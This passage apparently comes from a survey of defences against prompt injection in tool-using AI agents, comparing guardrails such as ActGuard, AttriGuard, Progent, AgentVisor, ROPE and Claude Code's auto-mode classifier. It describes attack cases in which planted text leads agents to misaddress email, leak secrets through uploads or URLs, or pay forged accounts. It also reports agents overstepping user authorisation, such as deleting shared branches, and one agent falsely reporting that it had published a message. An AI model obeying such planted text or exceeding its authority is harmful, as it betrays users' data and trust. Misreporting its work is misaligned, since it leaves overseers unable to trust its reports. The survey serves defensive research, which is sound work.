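| Rules, built and tested on the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, tested on runs held back from building them | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| XGBoost, tested on runs held back from training | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules, built on Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| XGBoost, trained and tested on separate parts of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | 96.8% | 96.4% |
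| Layer 3 judge alone, on Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Blocking hardly changes between tests, but the share of benign runs allowed falls by as much as 27 percentage points. Sequeira and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of examples, because they had only 126 benign runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They also note that users in these two benchmarks often leave the recipient or account number entirely to an untrusted document, so a legitimate value has the same origin as a planted one. Their own benchmark has 3,299 benign runs and includes requests that state some of these values directly.

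The last row shows the judge working without the first two layers. It allowed slightly more benign runs than the full XGBoost system and blocked slightly fewer attacks, but it added about 2.4 seconds to an average run. The full system consults the judge on only 3.1% of actions and adds less than a tenth of a second. The judge's results also depend heavily on its prompt. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

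By default, Layer 1 of the rule-based version allows any call whose detector results match none of the known rules, and the other layers never examine it. This is worrying because, under the published rule, a combination of results that never appeared in past runs passes without review, even though Sequeira and colleagues say that unfamiliar cases go to the judge.

### Matching the argument to earlier text

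ActGuard searches what the agent has read for passages that could explain the call, rather than asking the model for a source. With each call, the model also predicts one to three tools it may need next. If the next call uses one of these tools, ActGuard checks the arguments; otherwise, it looks for the passage that led to the unexpected tool.

The misaddressed report goes through the argument check, because `send_email` is exactly the tool to expect. ActGuard proceeds as follows:

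1. It splits earlier tool results into chunks of 80 to 180 characters and groups near-duplicates.
2. It uses the call's arguments as a search query and retrieves the five chunks closest in meaning. The outside address appears in the stranger's email, so that chunk should rank highly.
3. It adds the neighbouring chunks and gives them to a verifier, by default GPT-5 mini, along with the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results.
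4. If the verifier confirms an injection, ActGuard masks only the malicious chunks. The agent then writes the call again, and ActGuard repeats the check.

This search contributed more than any other part the designers tried removing. Without it, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Many of these attacks evidently used an expected tool with a changed argument.

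Finding the passage an argument came from does not establish whether the agent should have used it. The verifier's instructions treat an account number in a bill as legitimate if the user asked to pay the bill. This rule prevents false alarms on ordinary payments, but the verifier may also accept a false account number that looks like part of the bill.

### A score for passages that change the tool

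Suppose the stranger's email had instead told the assistant to upload the report to a website. The model now proposes `upload`, while ActGuard expected `send`. To find the responsible passage, ActGuard masks one chunk at a time and measures how the probabilities of the two tools change. For a chunk s, the contrastive score is:

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) ln [P(f | H) / P(f | H∖s)] − (1/|g|) ln [P(g | H) / P(g | H∖s)]

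f is the proposed tool, g is the expected one, H is the model's full context, and H∖s is that context with the chunk s masked. Dividing by |f| and |g|, the number of tokens in each name, keeps long names from looking less likely just because of their length.

The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that each name is one token.

| Masked passage | Probability of `upload` | Probability of `send` | Score |
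|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's instruction | 0.6 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.79 + 1.25 ≈ 3.04 |
| Harmless passage | 0.6 → 0.55 | 0.2 → 0.22 | 0.09 + 0.10 ≈ 0.18 |

Masking the instruction makes `upload` much less likely and `send` likely again, and the contrastive score counts both changes. A score based on `upload` alone would be 1.79. In tests with five models, the contrastive score detected more of the malicious passages than the simpler score.

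ActGuard's threshold is zero, so the harmless passage also goes to the verifier. A higher threshold gave the verifier less text to check but let more attacks succeed. The score therefore only narrows the search, and the verifier makes the decision.

The choice of verifier greatly affects legitimate work. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-5 mini, it caught slightly more malicious passages, but about 31% of the passages it flagged were harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5 mini. Utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%.

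By default, a small local model, Llama 3.1 8B, calculates the probabilities, whichever model runs the agent. The score therefore measures how a passage affects Llama, and a passage that strongly influences the agent might affect Llama less. Masking can also miss the influence of an instruction that appears in two chunks, because masking one leaves the other in place and the probabilities barely change. ActGuard therefore groups near-duplicates first.

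### ActGuard on three models

ActGuard's best-known AgentDyn figures come from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The results with the other two models are more mixed.

| Agent's model | Attack success, without → with ActGuard | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.07% → 2.14% | 35.36% → 47.50% | 46.67% → 48.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% → 2.32% | 7.68% → 26.07% | 5.00% → 26.67% |
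| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% → 0.00% | 67.68% → 57.50% | 70.00% → 60.00% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most capable of the three models on these tasks, resisted most attacks without help. ActGuard stopped the remaining 5% but lowered the agent's utility by about ten percentage points, with or without an attack. An organisation using a similar model would have to decide whether the added protection is worth the lost utility.

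ActGuard raised the Gemini agent's utility from 5.00% to 26.67% when nobody was attacking, so the gain can't come from stopping attacks. Much of it probably comes from new instructions that ActGuard gives the agent, including one to keep using tools until the task is complete. These instructions also tell the agent to treat outside content as untrusted, so part of the drop in attack success may come from them rather than from the tracing.

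### Running the agent again

In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary log, however detailed, cannot show that one step depended on another. Dependence concerns what would have happened if the earlier step had been different, so establishing it requires either an experiment, such as replaying the later step with something changed, or a system that tracks information as it flows. ActGuard's masking is a small experiment of this kind. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, uses a larger one that runs the whole step again.

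They begin with an ideal measure, the control effect of outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = ln p(c) − ln p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability that it does so when the text still supplies information but can no longer direct the agent. A large difference suggests that the text caused the call. Nobody can calculate the difference exactly, because many providers don't reveal the probabilities and no rewriting removes all of a text's influence while keeping all of its information. AttriGuard approximates it by checking whether the call appears again in a second run.

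The second run uses the same model, the same user request and the same past actions. Only the tool results differ. AttriGuard has a language model rewrite them in up to three ways:

- It turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into plain sentences.
- It turns instructions to the reader into descriptions. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it.
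- It weakens reasons and claims of necessity. A payment that is "required" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

Keeping the past actions fixed prevents AttriGuard from misclassifying harmless differences between two runs of an agent as an attack.

With the stranger's instruction weakened, the second run should propose sending the July report to Dana. AttriGuard then compares this call with the original. If the second run hadn't used `send_email`, AttriGuard would block the original call. If it had used the same tool with the same arguments, AttriGuard would allow it. Here the tools match but the recipients differ, so a language model judges whether the original call is still consistent with the user's request. The causal test therefore still depends on a model's judgement in this case, but the model can compare the suspicious call with a plausible alternative.

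AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check, because rewriting can damage details such as an account number. The original call keeps its exact arguments.

One extra run gives a rough estimate of how often the model would make the same call after the text is rewritten. If the model would still make the attacker's call about one time in ten, that run has about a 10% chance of reproducing it, and AttriGuard may then allow the call.

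AttriGuard had an attack success rate of 0% against four fixed types of attack with all four models tested. It reduced utility by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. When attackers knew the defence and could refine their text against it, the rate rose to 6.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in that test. He and colleagues left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. In these, the attack needed no tool, or the user had told the agent to take the decisive value from text the attacker could change.

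ActGuard and AttriGuard also give a reviewer different information. ActGuard identifies the passage that led to a call, so it can mask that passage and let the task continue. AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task, without identifying the text responsible. No controlled test compares the two. ActGuard's designers did not run one because AttriGuard's official software was unavailable when they finalised their experiments.

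Causal tests can also stop legitimate work, a problem raised in the subtitle of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026). Suppose Dana writes, "Please send the July report to my new address," and her email causes the agent to use that address. After AttriGuard rewrites the email, the agent may use the old address from the user's contacts in the second run, just as it would with the stranger's email. The test correctly shows that Dana's email changed the recipient, but the judge still has to decide whether it had the authority to do so.

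## Can a guardrail decide without tracing the source?

Some guardrails decide whether a tool call may run by checking whether it fits the user's request, or whether it could do harm at its destination. They do not trace where the call's content came from.

### Progent writes permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that gives the agent a separate set of permissions for each task. A policy sets these permissions through a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. Ordinary code applies the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call returns an error with the reason, so the agent can carry on with the task.

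A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. That is often too early to know the details. For the July report, the first policy might let the assistant search the contacts and files and send an email with this attachment, but it couldn't yet specify the recipient's address. Once the contacts lookup returns the address, the model can propose a stricter rule:

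`allow send_email when to = Dana's address`

The model reads tool results when it writes such an update, so a planted instruction may mislead it. Progent limits the damage by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks every possible argument to see whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not. If it does, the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. If the stranger's email persuades the model to add the outside address next to Dana's, the solver detects an expansion.

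But if the assistant reads the stranger's email before the policy restricts recipients, a misled model could narrow "any address" to the outside address. The solver would accept the change because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but the remaining permissions may still serve the attacker.

On AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without much loss of utility. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing in this test, and the 1.0% mainly reflects the quality of the policies the model wrote. When the initial policy was never updated, the rate was 2.5%.

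When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone or accept an attacker's address. The reviewer would have few requests to read, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires, such as planted text that steers the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. Shi and colleagues left two attack goals of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests.

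### AgentVisor's three tests

Progent's rules are cheap to apply, but someone or something has to write them in advance. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, instead have a second language model judge each call as it arrives. The model applies three tests in order, and the misaddressed July report should fail the last one:

- **Suitability:** Do the developer's instructions permit this assistant to use the tool? An office assistant may send email, so the call passes.
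- **Taint:** Does the goal of the call follow from the user's request? The user asked the assistant to send the report, so the call passes again.
- **Integrity:** Do the arguments match the people, files and limits that the user named or that earlier steps established? The address isn't Dana's, so the call should fail.

In the taint test, the model judges whether the goal makes sense for the task. Despite its name, the test doesn't follow labels through the system as FIDES does.

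The auditor never reads the raw emails or web pages. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned history with the name, arguments and a short summary of each earlier call. The integrity test depends heavily on these summaries. If one records only that the contacts lookup found one person, the auditor can't tell whether the address in the call is that person's. A fuller summary would help, but would also expose the auditor to more outside text.

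When a call fails a test, AgentVisor gives the agent the rule that the call broke and a description of what the user wanted. The agent then rewrites the call once, and AgentVisor runs the new version without auditing it, which breaks the principle of complete mediation. Ying and colleagues also tried two and three rounds of correction. Attack success stayed at 1.73%, utility under attack rose by less than two percentage points, and the time taken rose by up to 90%. The unaudited rewrite therefore seems to have done little harm in these tests, although they used standard attacks that were not designed to exploit it.

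AgentVisor's evaluation on AgentDojo used seven ways of wording the planted instruction. Six of them succeeded less than 4% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent, which left little for a guardrail to prevent. The seventh is more informative because it succeeded 45.14% of the time without a defense. AgentVisor reduced that rate to 0.69%, and utility under attack rose from 57.74% to 63.75%.

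Removing only the taint test raised the success rate of injected-text attacks to 13.33%, and removing only the integrity test raised it to 8.89%. The suitability test mattered most when the user was the attacker. Correction kept the agent useful under attack, with utility at 66.67% when the agent could try again and 13.33% when AgentVisor only blocked calls. These percentages would fit a sample of only 45 cases, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

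### A plan checked by ordinary code

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a guardrail that needs only one model call per task. Before the agent reads any tool results, a model turns the user's request into an intent graph, a plan that lists the goals, the tools each goal may use, any limits on the tools' arguments, and the steps that must come first. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds, and each check takes a few millionths of a second.

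Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs to see which calls the audit would have stopped. An attack counted as successful if it worked on the undefended agent and the audit would not have flagged its first malicious call. In the table, a flagged task is a legitimate task in which the audit would have blocked at least one call or marked it for review.

| Checks applied | Attack success | Benign tasks flagged | Benign tasks blocked |
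|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order of steps | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| All checks | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of permitted tools accounts for more than four-fifths of the reduction in attack success, because the attacker's goal in AgentDojo usually requires a tool that the user's task does not. In one case, the user asks for a summary of an event and who else is coming. The event's description contains an instruction to email an outsider. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email without examining its recipient.

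The July report has no such protection, because the user did ask for an email. Shavit's planner also has to leave an argument open if the agent will look up its value. The user gave Dana's name but not her address, so the misaddressed email would probably pass. Across the plans, 61% of steps left their arguments unconstrained, and the full audit allowed 10.6% of malicious calls.

The false alarms have a similar cause. Plans listed on average about four of the 11 to 28 available tools, and at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed one that the plan had left out. Many of the flagged calls only looked something up, so Shavit exempted tools that read the user's own data, on the reasoning that an attack does its damage when the agent later writes or sends something.

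Attack success measured at that harmful step stayed the same. The best compromise combined the exemption with the checks on tools and arguments but dropped the rules about order. It blocked 8.8% of benign tasks and let 4.3% of attacks reach their harmful step. Fetching a web page could not be exempt, because the address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted fetching from the full audit, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

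A reasoning model reviewed the calls that the audit still flagged. It received the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but no tool results, so it could not verify where an argument came from. When in doubt, it kept the flag. Without the exemption for lookups, it approved 23 of 73 benign calls and one of 238 malicious ones, an email search that could do no damage until the agent sent something. The share of benign tasks flagged fell from 40.8% to 34.2% on the set of plans used for this test. Adding the exemption brought it to 27.6%, and dropping the rules about order brought it to 21.1%.

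A replay can't show how an agent would react to a block, such as whether it would find another route to the attacker's goal or another way to finish the user's task. The recorded agent also ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Shavit ran a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent followed none of 20 injections, so the audit had no successful attacks to prevent.

A simpler defence may provide much of the same benefit. AgentDojo's tool filter has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs on the same tasks, the filter allowed 6.5% of attacks with no loss of utility. When Shi and colleagues tested it alongside Progent, the filter allowed more attacks and had lower utility than Progent.

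### Safe Url asks whether an address is already public

When an agent opens a link to read a page, it also sends the full address to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to load an address that contains private information. The user may not notice, because an agent can load an image or a link preview in the background.

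If a guardrail allows only well-known sites, its check on the first address may not cover the final one, because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list also produces many warnings about harmless sites, which trains people to click through the warnings.

OpenAI's Safe Url instead checks the exact address against a record of public web addresses. The company's crawler builds that record without access to users' conversations. If the address is in the record, the agent may fetch it automatically. If not, the agent has to try something else, or the user sees a warning with the information that would be sent and decides whether to continue.

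An address that appeared on the public web independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. Safe Url therefore gets useful evidence about the address's origin without tracing anything inside the agent. It covers navigation in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool, among other places. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar rule for Google's browser, which restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

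OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak user data through the URL itself. The page may still contain false information or instructions aimed at the agent. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the agent can still leak small amounts of data through its choice among URLs that are already public. FIDES leaves a similar gap.

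The check also has to run wherever an agent can open a link. According to Embrace The Red, the macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the check, and incomplete adoption is still a risk. Catching a confidential report sent as an email attachment requires a different check.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Coding agents run too many kinds of command for any list of safe destinations to cover. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a model that decides whether a call may run, as an alternative for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

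Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews some of the agent's actions. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier unless one of the user's narrow permission rules already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results, which might contain a prompt injection, and the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

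The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first decides to block. In it, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested this design on three sets of actions. One contains "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In a typical example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches of a project, and it starts to delete branches from the shared server.

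| Version | Benign calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 810 false alarms from the 10,000 calls but missed about five more of the 52 overeager actions. The 17% corresponds to nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The overeager actions were also accidents, not attacks. The synthetic leaks are closer to what an attacker would want, but they test whether the classifier recognises a leak, not whether it withstands someone trying to deceive it.

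In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a general request should not count as permission, but a direct request for the exact action can clear most blocks. Some rules, including the one against data leaks, apply whatever the user says. To carry out an action these rules block, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command personally.

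If Claude Code were handling the July report, the classifier would receive the request to send it to Dana and a call with an outside address, but not the contacts lookup or the stranger's email. Since the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, it should block the call. It would probably also block an email to Dana's real new address until the user confirmed it.

A blocked agent is told why and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

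### People approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had fixed another setting. In October, the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It argued mainly that approval prompts had stopped working as a check. Users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so people do say no when the question seems worth reading.

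Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate could be correct. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Combining their review with auto mode would hardly have helped, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

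The comparison probably understates how well people do in their own work. The testers had no project of their own to protect and knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on counting every question to the user as a safe outcome, as TokenWall's published results do.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers report that a sizable minority of the company's own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

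OpenAI responded with a similar design for Codex. Most actions run inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven, and three ended with a question to the user. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, since their own testers misled it.

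### Should the auditor read untrusted text?

According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex reviewer typically receives tool results along with the user's messages and the proposed action. Claude Code's classifier, AgentVisor's auditor and Shavit's reviewer do not receive tool results. A similar component in Chrome receives only a description of the proposed action. Parker concedes that Chrome's component has less context but says its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

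The argument for hiding the text from the auditor is that an instruction that misled the agent might mislead the auditor too. The auditor often doesn't need the text. Anthropic argues that if an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown server and the user never asked for that, the call is wrong whatever prompted it.

Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it was also given tool results and the agent's messages, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Given only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. These results support Anthropic's choice to hide tool results and agent messages when checking for overeager actions, but they can't show how much the hidden text would help when the source of a tool call's argument is in doubt.

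Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. ActGuard's verifier, by contrast, reads the suspect passages.

No experiment has settled which choice is better. Ying and colleagues attacked AgentVisor and a plainer auditor with text aimed at the auditor. The plainer one blocked so much legitimate work that its utility under attack was 53.95%, compared with 86.85% for AgentVisor. But they credit both the three tests and the hidden text for AgentVisor's result, so it doesn't show how much either one contributed.

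An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, covered both coding agents. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its reviewer switched on. Without a guardrail, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, while 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The difference between the products therefore mostly reflects the models rather than what their auditors read.

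An auditor that doesn't see tool results can still be exposed to an attacker's words, because the agent writes the arguments of each call and may copy those words into them. Shavit's reviewer is told to treat arguments as untrusted data, but Shavit did not test it against attacks written to persuade it. Claude Code's classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for the agent and may come from someone other than the user.

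A compromise is to let ordinary software establish particular facts and give the auditor only those. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code's classifier now receives the state of the project's files. Before the agent publishes code, the guardrail checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

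For the July report, the software could show the auditor that the address is not in the user's contacts and appears only in an email from an unknown sender. The auditor would then have the decisive evidence without reading the email, but the software would have to trace the address to produce that evidence.

Neither these facts nor the message itself would prove whether Dana wrote from a new personal account. The user can call her to find out, but only if the guardrail asks rarely enough that the user still reads its questions.

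## Which injected actions get through a check that is in place?

A guardrail can check a harmful action, apply its rules correctly, and still approve it. Suppose the stranger's email gets the assistant to attach a salary file to the message for Dana, without changing the recipient. The user asked for an email to Dana and her address comes from the contacts list, so every check on the recipient passes and the guardrail lets the assistant send the file.

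### The right destination with the wrong content

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that has to upload a status report. The agent works in a sandbox without network access, so a program outside the sandbox, called a mediator, sends its requests to approved services. In the attacks that use this route, text in the project's files contains an instruction to include a secret from the agent's configuration file in the upload. The sandbox can't stop the upload, because the mediator delivers it.

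The first set of experiments had 110 runs, with seven attack tasks and four harmless ones. The second had 300 runs, with 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. In both sets, the agent attempted each task twice under each of five configurations. Every run used a new fake secret. The researchers counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test services, the agent contacted the unapproved service, or a protected file changed. They checked the delivered requests and the files because a guardrail's log can record a block while the data leaves by another route.

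| Protection | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless runs completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Harmless runs completed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guardrail that checks destinations, not content | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guardrail, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
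| The same, with content matching | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

No attack caused observed harm in the strict sandbox, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. With the mediator, all of those uploads worked, but secrets also reached the approved service. The guardrail had access to the body of each request, but its rule covered only the destination. Moving the check elsewhere would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the policy.

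In the first set, the agent completed the user's task in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that did harm, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

Content matching compares each outgoing request with lines from the sensitive files. It blocked both disclosures in the first set but missed two in the second, both on the same task, because the secret appeared in a form that didn't match a complete line. In a separate study of 72 runs, it missed two more disclosures in which the agent had transformed the secret. The researchers' own detector missed three disclosures in that study, and they found these only by decoding the requests afterwards.

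They also tried a stricter rule, which refused all web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file. No attack did harm under this rule, but in harmless tasks it also refused all ten web requests and shell commands that the agent attempted after such a read. ToolGuardian's rule against external writes after sensitive reads has the same drawback.

### Rules for what may leave

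A mediator can list what the agent may publish instead of searching for secrets. Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule that accepted only four exact versions of a public status message. It rejected both attack uploads. It also rejected both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After all four refusals, the agent wrongly reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that ignored harmless formatting differences stopped both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads.

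With such a rule, the mediator doesn't have to detect the secret, however the agent has written it. But someone has to know the permitted message in advance. That is possible for a fixed status notice, but not for a summary of an article or a covering note for the July report. There is also very little evidence for the revised rule, since the researchers wrote it after seeing the first one fail and tested it in only four runs.

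A further 80 runs used an existing guardrail, SafeAgents, which combines a pattern scanner with a language-model judge. The judge reads only calls that the scanner refers to it. When the agent sent a transformed secret through the mediator, the scanner referred neither of the two calls, so the judge never saw them. Any guardrail that escalates only doubtful cases has this weakness, because improving the second check doesn't help when the first finds nothing suspicious. Another 12 runs had no usable result because the judge failed to return a readable answer. In a later replay of the same inputs with a longer output limit, the judge returned readable answers and blocked every call.

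These experiments all used one agent running on one local model, with tasks the researchers had written and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Each task ran only twice per configuration. Even for these tasks, no harm in 14 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 19%, and no harm in 36 runs with a rate of up to 8%. The researchers used their own mediator, so the results don't show how often commercial products fail in this way. They do show that approving a destination is not enough to protect the content, because one clear example is sufficient to establish that.

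In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure with a different guardrail. ROPE sets a rule for where the value of each sensitive tool argument may come from. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague named Alice. An instruction in the article leads the agent to send Alice a phishing link as well. ROPE accepts the recipient because the user named her, and it has no rule for the message text, which could legitimately be almost anything.

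Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, 21 were of this kind. An auditor that reads the whole payload, as TokenWall's does, could notice that nobody had asked for a link or a salary file. But it would have to judge what belongs in the message and could get that wrong.

### When the user delegates a value

Suppose the user says, "Pay the invoice in this email." The user hasn't given the account number, so the agent has to take it from text that someone else wrote. A genuine number and a forged one would produce nearly identical audit records, with the same source, tool and sink, and both would fit the request. For the invoice to be paid, the guardrail has to accept account numbers from emails, which lets forged ones through too.

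Ma and colleagues measured both outcomes on AgentDyn with an agent running on GPT-4o mini. They replaced ROPE's rules with two simple policies, one at each extreme.

| Where a sensitive value may come from | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Anything in the agent's environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Sources that ROPE chooses for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

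Without a defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks and 49.6% of attacks succeeded.

ROPE does better than either extreme because it adapts its rules to the request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model reads the request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. These can include the request, a sender the user named, or the user's records, such as past payments. A named sender counts only if the mail system has verified the account, so a stranger can't qualify by signing an email as Dana. Ordinary code then checks that the value appears in full in an accepted source.

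If the user says, "Send the report to the address in Dana's latest email," ROPE can accept an address from Dana's verified account and reject one from a stranger's. It would also reject an address sent from a new personal account, even if Dana had written the email.

The rule doesn't help when the guardrail can't verify who issued a bill. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it by following the instructions in the bill, which is the only place the account number appears. ROPE treats the whole bill as untrusted because it can't tell who wrote each part, so it refuses the payment even when nobody is attacking. Delegated values like this one account for 83 of the 96 failed harmless runs in which ROPE denied a call. In seven attacks, ROPE instead left a delegated value unrestricted, and the attacker's value passed.

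Agent-Sentry's language-model judge can allow the electricity payment, but it could also let a convincing fake invoice through. Sequeira and colleagues don't try to cover requests that are ambiguous even without an attacker, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

### Remedies for delegated values

Refusing to follow any instructions from third parties would stop much ordinary work. In AgentDyn, agents have to enter one-time passwords that arrive by email, follow links to accept invitations, and carry out to-do lists that colleagues have sent. In one task, the user says only that John has emailed about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. PromptGuard2, a filter, discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, so the agent can also lose instructions it needs for the task. With this filter and an agent running on GPT-4o, task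 completion was 60% without an attack and 20.8% under attack.

Li and colleagues point out that where an instruction appears is useful evidence of whether to trust it. A request to log in is more believable on a shop's own checkout page than in a customer review or an advertisement. A guardrail can use this evidence only if it records which part of the page the text came from, rather than listing the source only as "web page".

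For recurring bills, the guardrail can keep a list of known payees. If the user has paid the electricity company before, its account number is already in the payment records, and a forged number from a new bill would not match. The list doesn't help with the first payment, and it blocks a legitimate payment when a supplier changes banks. An injection could also still lead the agent to choose the wrong account from the list, because ROPE's guarantee covers only the origin of a value. This limits the damage, since the attacker can't introduce a new account.

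The user could also delegate less, by giving the account number themselves and letting the agent look up only the amount. Sequeira and colleagues consider this closer to how people would phrase such requests. It protects the most dangerous argument but leaves the user with some of the work they wanted to hand over.

User confirmation works only if the user can compare the value with independent evidence. If the guardrail shows the account number and the user checks it against the forged invoice it came from, the two will match. The confirmation prompt would be more useful if it showed that the account differs from the one used for previous bills. The user could then call the company on a number they already have.

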